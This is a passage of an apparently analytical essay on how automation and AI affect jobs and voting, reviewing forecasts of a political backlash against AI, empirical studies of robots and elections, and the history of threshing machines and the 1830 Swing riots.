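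The most radical demands came from outside Congress. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Johnson a memorandum on cybernation, its term for combining computers with self-regulating machines. The committee predicted almost unlimited production with less and less human labour, which would end the link between jobs and incomes. It therefore asked for an adequate income for every family as a right. It also objected that the official unemployment figure was 4 million when over 8 million people wanted work, partly because the figure excluded people who had given up looking.

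The committee wanted the machines to spread and rejected calls to slow technology down. Yet near the end of its list of proposals, it asked the government to use its licensing power to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation.

Johnson's *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964) had proposed a national commission on automation two weeks before the memorandum, and that August Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its fourteen members included the union leader Walter Reuther, IBM's Thomas Watson and the economist Robert Solow. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Output per hour had grown by about 3.2% a year since 1947, up from 2% before, which the commission considered a real acceleration but not a sharp break. It blamed high unemployment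 on weak demand and calculated that an extra 0.4 points of economic growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising between 1953 and 1960.

The commission still recommended far more than retraining. It wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, guarantee a minimum family income and provide fourteen years of free public education. Its three union members complained that the report lacked urgency, but they too asked for economic planning rather than limits on machines. The chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in the introduction that nobody should consider deliberately slowing technological progress.

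By then the issue was fading. Bowen credited the tax cuts and other fiscal policies from 1964 onward with much of the fall in unemployment, and he expected the Vietnam War to reduce it further. Unemployment was 3.8% in February 1966, the month the report came out, and people had begun to worry about inflation instead. Within a year of the training programme's start, officials had noticed how little schooling many applicants had, and over time they shifted its focus from skilled workers displaced by machines to the most disadvantaged. Congress did fund 200,000 public-service jobs under President Nixon, but Ginzberg attributes these to a weak labour market and soldiers returning from Vietnam.

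This episode gives some support to the early forecast. Fear of machines led to a law and a national commission, even though the commission concluded that machines had not caused the general rise in unemployment. But a recession had strengthened that fear, which faded when jobs came back, so the threat of machines alone may not have been enough to bring about the law and the commission.

The episode is also a problem for Hall's argument. Unemployment had risen by 2.1 points, just over his threshold, and many people blamed automation. The weak economy probably helped Kennedy win narrowly in 1960, as Hall's account of voting would predict. But the punitive demands never came, and Congress passed a retraining law with large majorities. Hall could reply that the link to automation was never clear enough, since experts disputed it from the start.

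The 1960s may also be a poor guide to a technology that can do a much wider range of work. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained in December 1966 that the commission had avoided this possibility. America's horses also grew in number and were fed more for decades, until there were some 20 million of them in 1910. Cars and tractors then replaced them, and no growth in demand could have kept them in work. The reviewer thought the real issue was how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines, and that votes would increasingly settle it.

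### Will AI decide the 2028 election?

Soon after OpenAI released its Deep Research agent in early 2025, Leicht predicted in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that arguments about jobs would crowd out most others about AI. People notice when a neighbour is laid off, and parties have decades of practice at promising to protect work. Leicht thought parties might act before AI had eliminated many jobs, because some measures would be very easy. They could stop helping the industry, for example by withdrawing support for new power supplies or quick building permits.

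Senator Bernie Sanders has followed almost exactly this course. According to Chueri and Törnberg, he published a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. Within months, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez turned his call for a data-centre moratorium into a bill. The moratorium remains a proposal, and the demand for it is based partly on expected job losses.

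Leicht expected the same pressure to split President Trump's coalition, because economic populists promise jobs while technology executives want AI to be developed quickly. The two sides had already clashed in December 2024 over visas for skilled foreign workers, and the executives had more or less won. AI safety campaigners would also have to decide whether to ally with unions. They had sought support from SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, for SB 1047, a California safety bill. Leicht warned that such alliances bring in voters but make it harder to persuade officials who favour the technology.

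The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that software developers were hardly resisting the automation of their own work. Leicht answered that the tools available then had not displaced anyone and that stronger ones would. This is fair, but it moves his forecast closer to Hall's, since it implies that even well-informed workers may not resist until the threat is plain.

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, expects AI policy to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, although it played no part in 2024. He cites two studies that found the abilities of leading models doubling about every four months. Eight doublings by the election would make them roughly 250 times more capable. He also cites polls in which 46% of voters viewed AI negatively and 26% positively, and he counts more than 1,200 AI bills that state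 legislators introduced in 2025.

Those bills range from disclosure rules to moratoria, and introducing a bill is more like stating a position than passing a law. McGuire also doesn't expect dislike of AI to be enough by itself. He thinks pressure will build as the disruption affects voters personally, so his forecast about jobs is that losses will come soon, not that opposition will come before them. The other causes he cites, including AI-assisted hacking, engineered viruses and government surveillance, could produce a backlash without any layoffs. Either way, his forecast requires a very large change in voters' priorities, since hardly any named AI as their top priority in the spring 2026 polls.

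## The forecast that displaced workers will blame something other than AI

Hall's forecast depends on a public story that blames AI for lost jobs, and McGuire's depends on voters connecting trouble in their own lives with the technology. Industrial robots have been taking factory jobs in Western Europe and the United States since the 1990s without either happening. Where robots spread fastest, more people voted for nationalists who promised to limit immigration and trade, and in the United States more people stopped voting. Few politicians campaigned against the robots. If office workers who lose their jobs to AI respond the same way, AI could affect how people vote for years without much change in how it is regulated.

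Either misattribution or resignation could produce this result. Workers who misattribute a job loss blame the wrong cause, for example by blaming immigrants when a machine replaced them. Resigned workers blame the right cause but expect no help. Better information might correct misattribution, but it does nothing for workers who already know a machine replaced them and think no government could have stopped it.

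### What robots did to votes and turnout

*We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) studied 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between the early 1990s and 2016. It used a shift-share design based on the industries each region had before robots spread. Firms tend to buy robots in good times, when voters may also be happier with mainstream parties, which could hide part of the effect of robots on voting. The study therefore used robot adoption in the same industries in other countries as an instrumental variable.

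Radical-right parties, such as the National Front in France and the UK Independence Party, won 5.7% of the vote on average. An increase in robot exposure of one standard deviation (a typical difference between regions) raised their share by 1.8 percentage points.

Individual exposure is harder to measure. A man who lost a car plant job to robots may now clean a restaurant, and his current job would make him look safe from automation. Anelli and colleagues instead estimated which jobs each of about 98,000 voters would probably have held in the early 1990s, given their age, sex, education and region. They multiplied the automation risk of those jobs by the pace of robot adoption in the voter's country. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the probability of a radical-right vote by 2.8 percentage points, or by 1.3 when the risk scores came from workers' own opinions about technology.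 In the version published in 2021, voters at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than voters at the 25th, according to the researchers' employer, Bocconi University.

The exposed voters moved towards parties that were both right-wing and protectionist, and away from the pro-trade left and the liberal right. Protectionist left-wing parties made no measurable gain. People who were more exposed were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics, which fits the idea that job loss increases distrust of elites.

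Hostility to immigrants is probably only part of the explanation. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) found that the link between robots and radical-right support remains after controlling for nativism, fear of losing status, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. If robots affected votes only by turning people against immigrants, the link should have disappeared, unless the survey measured those attitudes badly. Some of these voters may have wanted protection of any kind, or a way to punish whoever was in charge.

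The evidence for a turn to the right is also more mixed than these numbers suggest. Gingrich (2019), in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, pooled 20 waves of an international survey and found that workers exposed to technological change were more likely to vote for both right-wing populists and the mainstream left. Anelli and colleagues found that the mainstream left, if anything, lost votes. The results may differ because the two studies measured exposure differently.

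In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared the growth in robot exposure from 2011 to 2015 with the change in the Republican vote share between the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections across 3,108 US counties. One more robot per thousand workers was associated with a 2.0-point rise in the Republican share. The estimate fell to 0.5 points once they controlled for demographics, manufacturing, offshoring, Chinese imports and differences between states, and rose to 1.3 when they used each area's 1980 industry mix as an instrument. They also tried robot adoption in Europe as an instrument, but with the full set of controls it was too weak to be informative.

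Using the 1.3 estimate, they calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and so the presidency, if robot exposure had grown 95% less. In this calculation she wins Pennsylvania by one hundredth of a percentage point. With the 0.5 estimate, only Michigan switches and Trump still wins by 290 electoral votes to 248. Robots probably helped Trump, but whether they elected him depends on which estimate one uses.

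Other people responded to robots by not voting. Chugunova, Juanmarti and colleagues (2021), in *Robots, China and Polls*, found that one more robot per thousand workers over eight years lowered turnout in presidential elections by 0.64 points, or about nine voters for every thousand workers. They estimate that robots kept 720,000 Americans from voting in each eight-year period between 2000 and 2016. The estimated effect on turnout in House elections was also negative, but could not be distinguished from zero. In a separate survey of more than 12,000 people, those with one standard deviation more exposure to robots were 11% or 15% less likely to have voted (the paper contains both figures). Chinese imports cut household incomes by a similar amount but had no such effect on turnout.

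Lower turnout could account for part of the swing to Trump. Chugunova and colleagues count about 803 voters per thousand workers. If a county splits evenly between the parties and all nine people who stop voting are Democrats, the Republican share rises from 50% to about 50.6% without anyone changing sides. This is an upper limit, since some of the nine would surely have been Republicans, but it is as large as Frey and colleagues' lowest estimate of the swing. People who stay at home put no pressure on anyone to regulate, so the fall in turnout is the strongest evidence against the expectation that job losses will produce a movement.

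### Whom people blame

A vote for a nationalist doesn't show what the voter blames for job losses. Wu (2021), in *Misattributed blame?*, studied this question using the 2016 American National Election Studies, a nationally representative survey. She sorted about 2,650 workers into occupations based on how they described their work, and gave each occupation an estimated automation risk between 0 and 1. She then compared their opinions, holding constant their education, income, party, nationalism, feelings about other ethnic groups, and their jobs' exposure to imports and offshoring.

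Workers with a risk of 1 had about 60% higher odds of giving a more restrictive answer on immigration than workers with a risk of 0, and about 40% higher odds of giving a more hostile answer on free-trade agreements. The same survey asked people to name the country's most important problem, and three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

The workers most at risk from machines may also be the ones whom trade and immigration actually hurt, in which case they are blaming the right things. To check this, Wu repeated the analysis for people whose jobs imports barely affect, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, and found the same pattern. This is a reasonable test for trade but a poor one for immigration, because immigrants also work as servers, and a server may resent the competition for reasons unrelated to machines.

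Wu also examined people without jobs, using their previous occupations. Those who had left heavily automated occupations were more hostile to trade and immigration, while people still working in such occupations were friendlier to trade than other workers. This fits misattribution if workers who keep their jobs through automation have little to be angry about. But the jobless group includes people who left the labour force for any reason, and Wu could not tell which of them had lost work to automation.

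She found no link between automation risk and attitudes to technology, but she measured those attitudes by support for government spending on science and technical education. Her finding is weaker evidence than it seems for the forecast that technology policy will be left alone, because a cashier can want both better science teaching and a ban on self-checkout machines.

Experiments can test this more directly because the researcher controls what people are told about the cause. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, surveyed 2,977 Americans and gave them a news story about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its workers. Some read that machines would do part of the work, while others were given no cause. Mentioning machines did not change support for retraining, financial help, taxes on firms, regulation, tariffs or limits on immigration. People who read about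 machines were more likely to think the company was justified. They worried more about American jobs in general, but no more about their own.

Ladreit looked separately at people who said they had once lost a job to robots or foreign competition. When the story gave no cause, this group supported tariffs and immigration limits more than others did. When the story named machines as the cause, the difference disappeared. This is the most direct evidence for misattribution, but it comes from a subgroup, and one that mixes people displaced by robots with people displaced by imports.

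Her experiment also suggests that correcting the mistake won't by itself turn people against the machines, since readers as a whole did not become more in favor of taxing or regulating the firms.

In early 2021, Chugunova and colleagues asked 835 Americans to read a story about factory layoffs caused by labour-saving technology, foreign competition (particularly from China) or reorganisation. Among those who read about technology, 49.5% thought the layoffs were inevitable, compared with 30.3% of those who read about trade. Only 6% of the technology group thought the federal government could have prevented the layoffs, compared with 21% of the trade group. Still, those who read about technology agreed more strongly that the problem gets too little political attention.

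Other experiments mostly had similar results. According to Ladreit, the economists Di Tella and Rodrik found that stories about trade layoffs created strong demand for protection, while stories about automation had fairly small effects on demand for protection or financial help. But she also reports that in a later experiment by Wu, reading about automation made people more willing to restrict companies' use of new technology.

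Some older polls don't fit well with the forecast that displaced workers will blame something other than AI. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which 35% of jobless Americans aged 25 to 54 gave technology as one reason they were not working, slightly more than the 32% who mentioned jobs going overseas. In a 2017 Pew Research Center poll, 58% of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could hand over to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper than people. Many Americans, then, were aware of automation and would have accepted limits on it if someone had proposed them. But no major candidate made automation a theme in 2016. Clinton was the only one who acknowledged the challenge it posed, according to Wu, and her campaign website mentioned it six times in the election cycle.

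### Why machines escaped the blame

When a company moves a factory abroad, local people see it close and know where the work went, but automation happens inside factories that stay open. Between 1987 and 2018, American manufacturing output almost doubled while employment in the industry fell by about 30%. Yet a 2017 poll that Wu cites found that only 26% of Americans knew that output had risen as jobs disappeared. People who think output fell will naturally suspect that foreigners took the jobs.

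Robots can also cut jobs by reducing hiring. Anelli and colleagues cite German research which found that robots left fewer manufacturing jobs for people entering the labour market. A young man who would once have worked at a car plant is never laid off, so he has no job loss to explain and no former employer to be angry with.

Workers who lose a job depend heavily on their employer to explain why. A company that replaces staff with machines can describe the cut as restructuring, as the story in Ladreit's control group did, and leave people to find a reason themselves. Politicians readily offer one. Wu argues that immigrants and foreign workers make a convenient target because voters can picture them as rivals who gain what others lose, and because a wall or a tariff sounds like a simple remedy. Arguing for less efficient factories is much harder, because most people like what technology does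 for them. Few would give up cash machines to bring back bank tellers.

Fear of losing status matters as well as loss of income. In European Social Survey data for eleven Western European countries, radical-right voting rises with automation risk mainly among people who say they are living comfortably or coping on their present income, most clearly among those who are coping. People already in serious difficulty don't move to the radical right as their risk rises, and those in the worst position tend to leave the mainstream left and abstain.

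The French presidential election of 2012 followed the same pattern. Marine Le Pen, the National Front candidate, won 35% of blue-collar workers in secure circumstances and 20% of those in insecure ones. People who feel they are losing status may be drawn more to a promise to restore the country as it used to be than to an unemployment cheque.

This makes it doubtful that compensation would end the reaction. Gingrich found that differences in how countries compensated workers had little effect on exposed workers' votes. Where spending and labour-market rules had an effect, they increased votes for both the left and the populist right. Anelli and colleagues add that left-wing parties' promises of redistribution became less believable after the financial crisis, and that weaker unions no longer tie factory workers to those parties. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the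 radical right study finds*, Stanig said he suspected that the decline of unions helps to explain why the reaction was right-wing, but he was still collecting the data to test this.

### Whether AI can escape it too

People have sometimes blamed machines. During the Luddite risings of 1811 to 1813, English textile workers, most of whom could not vote, smashed the machines they thought were ruining them. In the automation scare of the early 1960s, people probably made the opposite mistake to the one forecast here, blaming machines for the effects of a weak economy.

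AI could attract blame in the same way, because it is much more noticeable than robots were. Most people could not name a company that makes industrial robots, but millions use AI products by name, and executives such as Amodei predict job losses in public. Employers, who once had little reason to mention machines, now often cite AI when they announce job cuts. If they keep doing so, workers could blame AI for losses that high interest rates caused.

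The political obstacles to blaming AI have also shrunk. In 2021, Wu wrote that no prominent politician had turned automation into a story of "us" against "them". Democratic fundraising emails have since begun to do so, with billionaires as "them", and Senator Sanders's data-centre moratorium is as simple a remedy as a tariff. Anger at elites drew voters' attention away from robots because it was directed at politicians and international institutions. The owners of AI companies are among the richest and best-known people in the world, so the same anger could now draw voters' attention to technology policy.

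AI also threatens different people than robots did. Frey and colleagues describe low-skilled men as the main victims of robots and college-educated women as the winners. In the European data, production workers were the occupational group most inclined to vote for the radical right, and people in social and cultural professions were the least inclined. Translators and writers are unlikely to join car workers in voting for nationalist parties in large numbers. They could still blame foreign competition, though, and programmers who cannot find work may blame visas for skilled foreigners or the transfer of their work to cheaper countries.

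An executive who predicts mass unemployment from AI tells workers whom to blame, but the prediction may also persuade them that the change is unstoppable. In the experiment by Chugunova and colleagues, people knew that technology had caused the layoffs, and this knowledge was associated with the belief that government could do little. People who blame AI will demand restrictions only if they also think restrictions would work. Visible successes, such as a contract that keeps human staff or a town that blocks a data centre, might therefore matter more to the politics of AI than further warnings about jobs.

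Even workers who blame AI may vote for parties that want more of it. Radical-right politicians, who gained the most support from the spread of robots in Europe, have so far favoured promoting AI about as much as the mainstream right has in parliament. If displaced clerks vote for them because of immigration, their votes will help to speed up AI adoption. This is the strongest reason to think that AI policy could stay the same even if support for populists surges.

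But these parties' position on technology doesn't look firmly held. Their appeal rests on a vague promise of protection, which Anelli and colleagues note has sometimes included taxing companies that adopt robots. In 2017 Le Pen said that the robotisation of work raised "many legitimate fears". The parties made their speeches in favour of AI when few of their voters had lost anything to it. A party that relies on its voters' fear of decline can easily change its position on machines if those voters start to complain about them.

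## The forecast that people who gain from AI will outweigh those who fear it

The fourth forecast is that AI will win more supporters than opponents, and that attempts to restrict it will fail because too many people benefit from it. Robots changed votes mainly through the people they harmed, but new technology also brings some people higher pay, bigger profits or cheaper goods, and those people vote and lobby too. Nobody has set out this forecast as fully as Hall or Leicht set out theirs. The case for it comes from research on British workers and computers, on the politics of Europeans in jobs that AI can affect, and on the American elections of 2020 and 2024.

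### How the same software can help or replace a worker

The same AI software can substitute for workers or complement them. Substitution means that AI does a task someone used to do, which reduces demand for that person's work. Complementarity means that AI raises what a worker can produce, and often her pay.

Suppose an accounting firm has ten bookkeepers, who each look after 20 clients at $100 a month. AI halves the time each client takes. If the firm keeps its 200 clients, it needs only five bookkeepers. If it cuts the fee to $60 and attracts 440 clients, it needs eleven. Each bookkeeper brings in $2,400 a month instead of $2,000, so the firm can afford to pay them more. The bookkeepers are equally exposed to AI in both cases.

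*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) explains the two effects with three imaginary workers. AI can do all of Bob's tasks. It takes over some of Alice's but creates new ones that need her judgement, and it can do none of Charles's. Even Bob may keep his job if replacing him costs too much or his employer grows enough to need more people like him. The fourth forecast assumes most exposed workers are like Alice, or at least believe they are.

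People who use AI have some reason to expect to gain from it. *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, by Lichtinger, reviews studies of people using AI in ordinary work. With AI, less experienced customer-support agents resolved 30% more issues an hour, and college-educated professionals wrote better, with the weaker writers improving most. But Lichtinger warns that such experiments leave out several ways AI could affect incomes. An experiment that gives writers ChatGPT for an afternoon can't show whether their employers will need fewer writers next year. And if AI lets a beginner nearly match a veteran, employers may stop paying extra for experience.

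### The ordinary winners of the computer age

Most research on technology and politics is about people who lost their livelihoods or billionaires who founded technology companies. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (2022), Gallego, Kurer and Schöll studied the large group in between, whom they call ordinary winners. These are skilled workers who can use new technology at work and whose pay rises slowly and steadily because of it.

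Researchers followed 61,071 British workers between 1997 and 2017 and measured the value of computers, software and communications equipment per employee in each worker's industry. They compared each person with herself across the years she stayed in the same industry, so fixed traits such as personality or family background can't explain the results.

When an industry added £1,000 of digital equipment per worker, a graduate's take-home pay rose by about £770 a year. A worker with no qualifications lost about £310 a year and was slightly more likely to be unemployed at the next survey interview. People with degrees or similar higher qualifications, who made up 39% of the sample in 2015, gained without any added risk of unemployment. Workers with A-levels, the exams British pupils take at 18, earned a little more but faced a slightly higher risk of unemployment. If they are counted as winners,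 61% of the sample gained and about 20% clearly lost.

Among graduates, the same £1,000 raised support for the Conservatives by about 0.6 percentage points and support for whichever party was in government by about 1.5. Graduates also became more likely to vote. Workers with no qualifications moved away from the Conservatives and seemed to move towards the UK Independence Party, but that second estimate is very imprecise. Using digital investment in the same American industries as an instrumental variable gave larger effects. Investment in other kinds of equipment had no effect, so these workers were probably not just responding to a thriving industry.

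The winners therefore outnumbered the losers and became more likely to vote, as the fourth forecast requires. But the main estimates leave out people who lost their jobs and dropped out of the labour force, who had the most reason to be angry. The winners also may not have known that computers had raised their pay. Those who were pleased with their salaries and voted for the government were not thereby asking it to speed up technology. Such votes help AI adoption only if the government already favours it, which governments do more often than opposition parties, according to Chueri and Törnberg's analysis of parliamentary speeches.

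### What exposed Europeans think

Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the most direct argument that AI exposure produces contented voters. Highly exposed workers tend to expect better pay and prospects, even though many people fear that AI will destroy jobs. Lall argues that workers who expect higher incomes without much more risk have less use for a welfare state. Using observational data from Western Europe and an original experiment, he found that people in more exposed occupations were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. The experiment is valuable because exposed workers also tend to be well educated and well paid, and may prefer mainstream conservatives for those reasons.

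*How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* reaches the opposite conclusion about the radical right. It uses three rounds of the European Social Survey in 26 countries and estimates exposure by comparing the abilities described in AI patents with the tasks in each occupation. More exposed workers were more likely to support radical-right parties, seemingly because they blamed migration and lost trust in politics, as many workers exposed to robots did. But the interviews took place between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT, when few of these workers can have had much experience of AI at work.

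The two studies cover different countries and jobs, which could explain part of the conflict. Knotz (2025), in *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution*, also uses the European Social Survey and offers another explanation. He measured exposure and complementarity separately. Workers with high exposure and high complementarity were less supportive of redistribution and right-wing populists. A surgeon might be an example, if AI can advise her on much of her work but patients still want her to operate. Workers with high complementarity but low exposure were more supportive of both. This suggests that exposure produces contented voters only when workers also stand to benefit. The contentment has weakened over the past two decades and the opposite effect has grown stronger, which is a bad sign for the fourth forecast.

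These three studies measure views on compensation and parties, but a worker can oppose higher welfare spending and still want AI kept out of her profession. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, asked about limits on AI directly. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 British adults who had ChatGPT accounts three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The users became warmer towards AI and less supportive of government limits on it, and were no more afraid for their own jobs.

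The users also moved left, favouring more generous social policy. The researchers suggest that users expected to benefit themselves but worried about others. If so, people who gain from AI might oppose restricting it but support compensation, and unions that fail to get a ban could still find them useful allies. But the effect on attitudes may not last, because participants used AI for about half an hour, and the ChatGPT of 2023 could do far less of their work than current models can.

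Even workers who expect AI to replace them don't necessarily turn against it. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), a study supported by Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Workers who thought AI more likely to replace their own job within ten years took a less negative view of its effect on politics, and were no more likely to vote for populists. Jacobs can't tell which belief came first, and enthusiasts may expect AI to be able to do more, including their own jobs. But workers who expected AI to damage jobs across their industry were more pessimistic about politics, especially if they valued their work for reasons other than money.

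### AI hiring and the 2024 presidential election

Antoniades and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that AI adoption has already changed votes. They compared the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections in 2,715 American counties. Economists measure the demand for workers by tightness, the number of vacancies per unemployed person, and the researchers wanted the share of tightness that came from AI jobs. They used a version of the shift-share design:

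county's AI shock = sum over occupations of (occupation's share of county jobs around 2009 × change in the share of that occupation's vacancies that ask for AI skills)

A shock one standard deviation larger, or roughly one more AI vacancy in every thousand, raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points. Democrats lost ground nationally between the two elections, so this mostly means they lost less where AI hiring grew faster. The estimate controls for robots, Chinese imports, Covid-19 and union strength. The researchers found no such effect between 2016 and 2020, when few firms had adopted AI.

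They give two explanations. The first is economic voting, in which people reward the president's party for a good local economy. In counties where Republicans had won more than 70% of the vote, Democrats gained about 5 points. Moderates drove this gain, and they also reported less unemployment and a better economy. The second is a change in who lives in a county. AI jobs attract graduates, who tend to vote Democratic, and the share of graduates rose in Democratic areas but not in Republican strongholds. Democrats gained about 2 points in Democratic strongholds.

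The result is less solid than it looks, partly because the measure doesn't capture tightness. It divides AI vacancies per unemployed person by total vacancies per unemployed person, so unemployment cancels out and only the AI share of vacancies remains. Suppose a county with a single occupation has 1,000 vacancies, two of which ask for AI skills. A recession halves the vacancies to 500 and doubles unemployment, but the two AI vacancies remain. The AI share rises from 0.2% to 0.4%. By the study's estimate, this should give the Democrats about 6.8 points, although the county is worse off.

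The measure also counts jobs that employers create and misses those they cut. A company that replaces twenty clerks with one AI specialist raises the county's score. This omission seems to matter. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024) measured local AI exposure in a similar way, by the growth of AI-related professions, and found that exposure reduced overall employment in American local labour markets between 2000 and 2020. Voters in such places may have seen little prosperity to reward with their votes.

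The size of the effect is also hard to believe. In a county with 40,000 voters and 2,000 vacancies, two extra AI vacancies would be associated with 1,360 extra Democratic votes. Two jobs can't directly change that many votes, so they must reflect something wider, perhaps a growing local economy or an influx of graduates. The vacancy changes are the county's own, so local conditions could affect both hiring and votes. Most shift-share studies guard against this by using national changes instead.

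Brookings notes that Democrats were already more likely to hold AI-exposed jobs, which helps explain why they use AI more at work. *The Politics of AI*, by Nicholas Bloom and Christos Makridis, reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The gap became statistically insignificant after controlling for education, and Republicans used AI slightly more when the comparison was also limited to people in the same occupations and industries. Antoniades and colleagues compared changes within counties, which removes fixed differences between counties, but the counties where AI hiring grew may also have been moving towards the Democrats for other reasons.

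Even if the estimate is right, it may not apply to the next election. If the effect came mostly from voters rewarding the president's party, then the Democrats, for a good economy, an AI boom should help the Republicans in 2028 and an AI slump should hurt them. The 2024 election also came only two years after ChatGPT's release, and Antoniades and colleagues warn that graduates could face more displacement later. A Democratic vote doesn't show support for AI either. Democratic voters now want more intervention than Republicans do, so AI hiring may have helped the party that is more likely to regulate AI.

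### Who else gains from faster adoption

Workers who use AI are only part of the coalition that could support enablement. Other groups benefit whether or not they use AI themselves, as agribusiness did from farm machinery.

Investors have the most concentrated interest, since the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expect rapid progress to concentrate wealth at the top. Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, reports that the private equity firm Blackstone, the Japanese investor SoftBank and OpenAI are among the backers of a new group, the American Infrastructure Alliance. The group plans campaigns in seven states to prevent moratoria on data-centre construction. This effort is separate from the industry's spending on election campaigns.

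Companies that adopt or sell AI have similar reasons to oppose restriction. A robotaxi saves money mainly because it needs no driver. The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, want to require a "safety operator" in every robotaxi, which would remove most of the saving. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the companies reply that human drivers cause too many deaths and injuries to justify keeping them once the technology is safer.

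The building trades give the coalition a large working-class membership in politically important states, which investors can't. Unions of electricians, plumbers, ironworkers, sheet-metal workers and insulators have joined the alliance. Their members build data centres, and AI threatens their work much less than a clerk's. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides. But the trades gain from construction, not from what employers later do with AI. An electricians' union could consistently support both a new data centre and a law against automated firing, so it may not help the companies on most workplace rules.

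Consumers are the largest group that could benefit, through cheaper services and perhaps safer roads, but each gains too little to campaign for AI, as Olson's argument predicts. They also have to live near data centres, which 67% viewed unfavourably and 18% favourably in the alliance's own Ohio poll. Nichols reports that opinion flipped when the companies promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. But pollsters testing a campaign's promises usually describe them at their most attractive, and voters may not believe the same promises from a company.

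Governments want growth, investment and tax revenue. The 2024 Republican platform promised to remove policies that hinder AI innovation, and President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to dismantle what it called unnecessary barriers, as The National (2025) reported. State governors competed for data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, championed them, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, celebrated a $20 billion Amazon investment in 2025.

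### What would turn supporters into opponents

Both governors changed course in August 2026 as public anger over data centres grew. Abbott halted approvals for new data centres and later said the companies had "dug their own grave", and Shapiro signed an order tightening the rules. Governments therefore look like the least reliable members of the coalition, since they supported AI investment for its popularity as well as its revenue. Higher electricity bills threatened that popularity even without large job losses.

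The building trades are less likely to switch while the contracts last. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), published a week after the midterm elections, Stephen Lerner urged the whole labour movement to turn against data centres. That would require electricians to give up work they have now to protect other people's jobs later. More realistically, Jacobin suggests that construction unions can demand job protection and a share of the profits in return for their support, because the companies need them as allies against a hostile public. The trades would then support conditions on AI while still opposing a ban. A fall in data-centre investment would remove their reason to defend the industry.

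Skilled workers matter most to the forecast because of their numbers. If AI divided workers as computers did in Britain, with 61% gaining and 20% losing, about a third of the winners would have to become losers before the two groups were equal in size. AI could cause such a large change more easily than computers could. As Albanesi et al. (2024) point out, AI can automate non-routine work that highly skilled people do, so economists can no longer assume that new technology will complement these workers.

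The change would probably divide the members of each profession before it turned whole professions against AI. An experienced programmer may earn more with the same tools that persuade her employer not to hire a graduate. The payroll data on young and experienced American workers fit this pattern so far. Inglese (2025) is testing the political consequences in *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, using British survey data from 2017 to 2024. He expects people whose job prospects suffer because of AI to move left and towards challenger parties. Antoniades and colleagues cite his work as evidence that the young may already be moving left.

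If experienced workers keep their gains, they could remain a large, well-organised group standing in the way of restrictions on AI, even while graduates struggle. The forecast would be wrong if employers began to replace experienced workers too, and the earliest sign would be falling pay or fewer vacancies for them in occupations exposed to AI. Higher graduate unemployment alone would not overturn the forecast unless graduates' parents and older colleagues came to see it as a warning about their own jobs.

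## What farm machinery did to political alliances, and when

The share of working Germans employed in agriculture fell from about 62% in 1800 to 1.4% by the late 2010s (Samuels and Thomson, 2020, *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?*). Machines were one of several causes. Farm machinery is useful for judging forecasts about AI because the disputes over it are mostly finished, so historians can say who lost, who changed sides and how long the political response took.

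### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

English farm labourers spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain loose from the harvested crop with a flail. According to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020), this work supplied up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but early models were expensive and unreliable, and adoption sped up only after 1810, as prices fell. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much as before, and a water-powered one about ten times as much. Women and boys could operate the machines, so the men who had threshed by hand did not get better jobs.

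Labourers in Kent began to riot in August 1830. The unrest took its name from Captain Swing, an imaginary leader whose signature appeared on threatening letters to farmers. The riots reached 45 counties and included more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

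Nobody had kept a register of threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from January 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned one. Many of the advertisements offered a farm for sale or lease along with its machine. Caprettini and Voth added the machines listed in the Board of Agriculture's surveys, then compared where machines and riots were recorded across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others.

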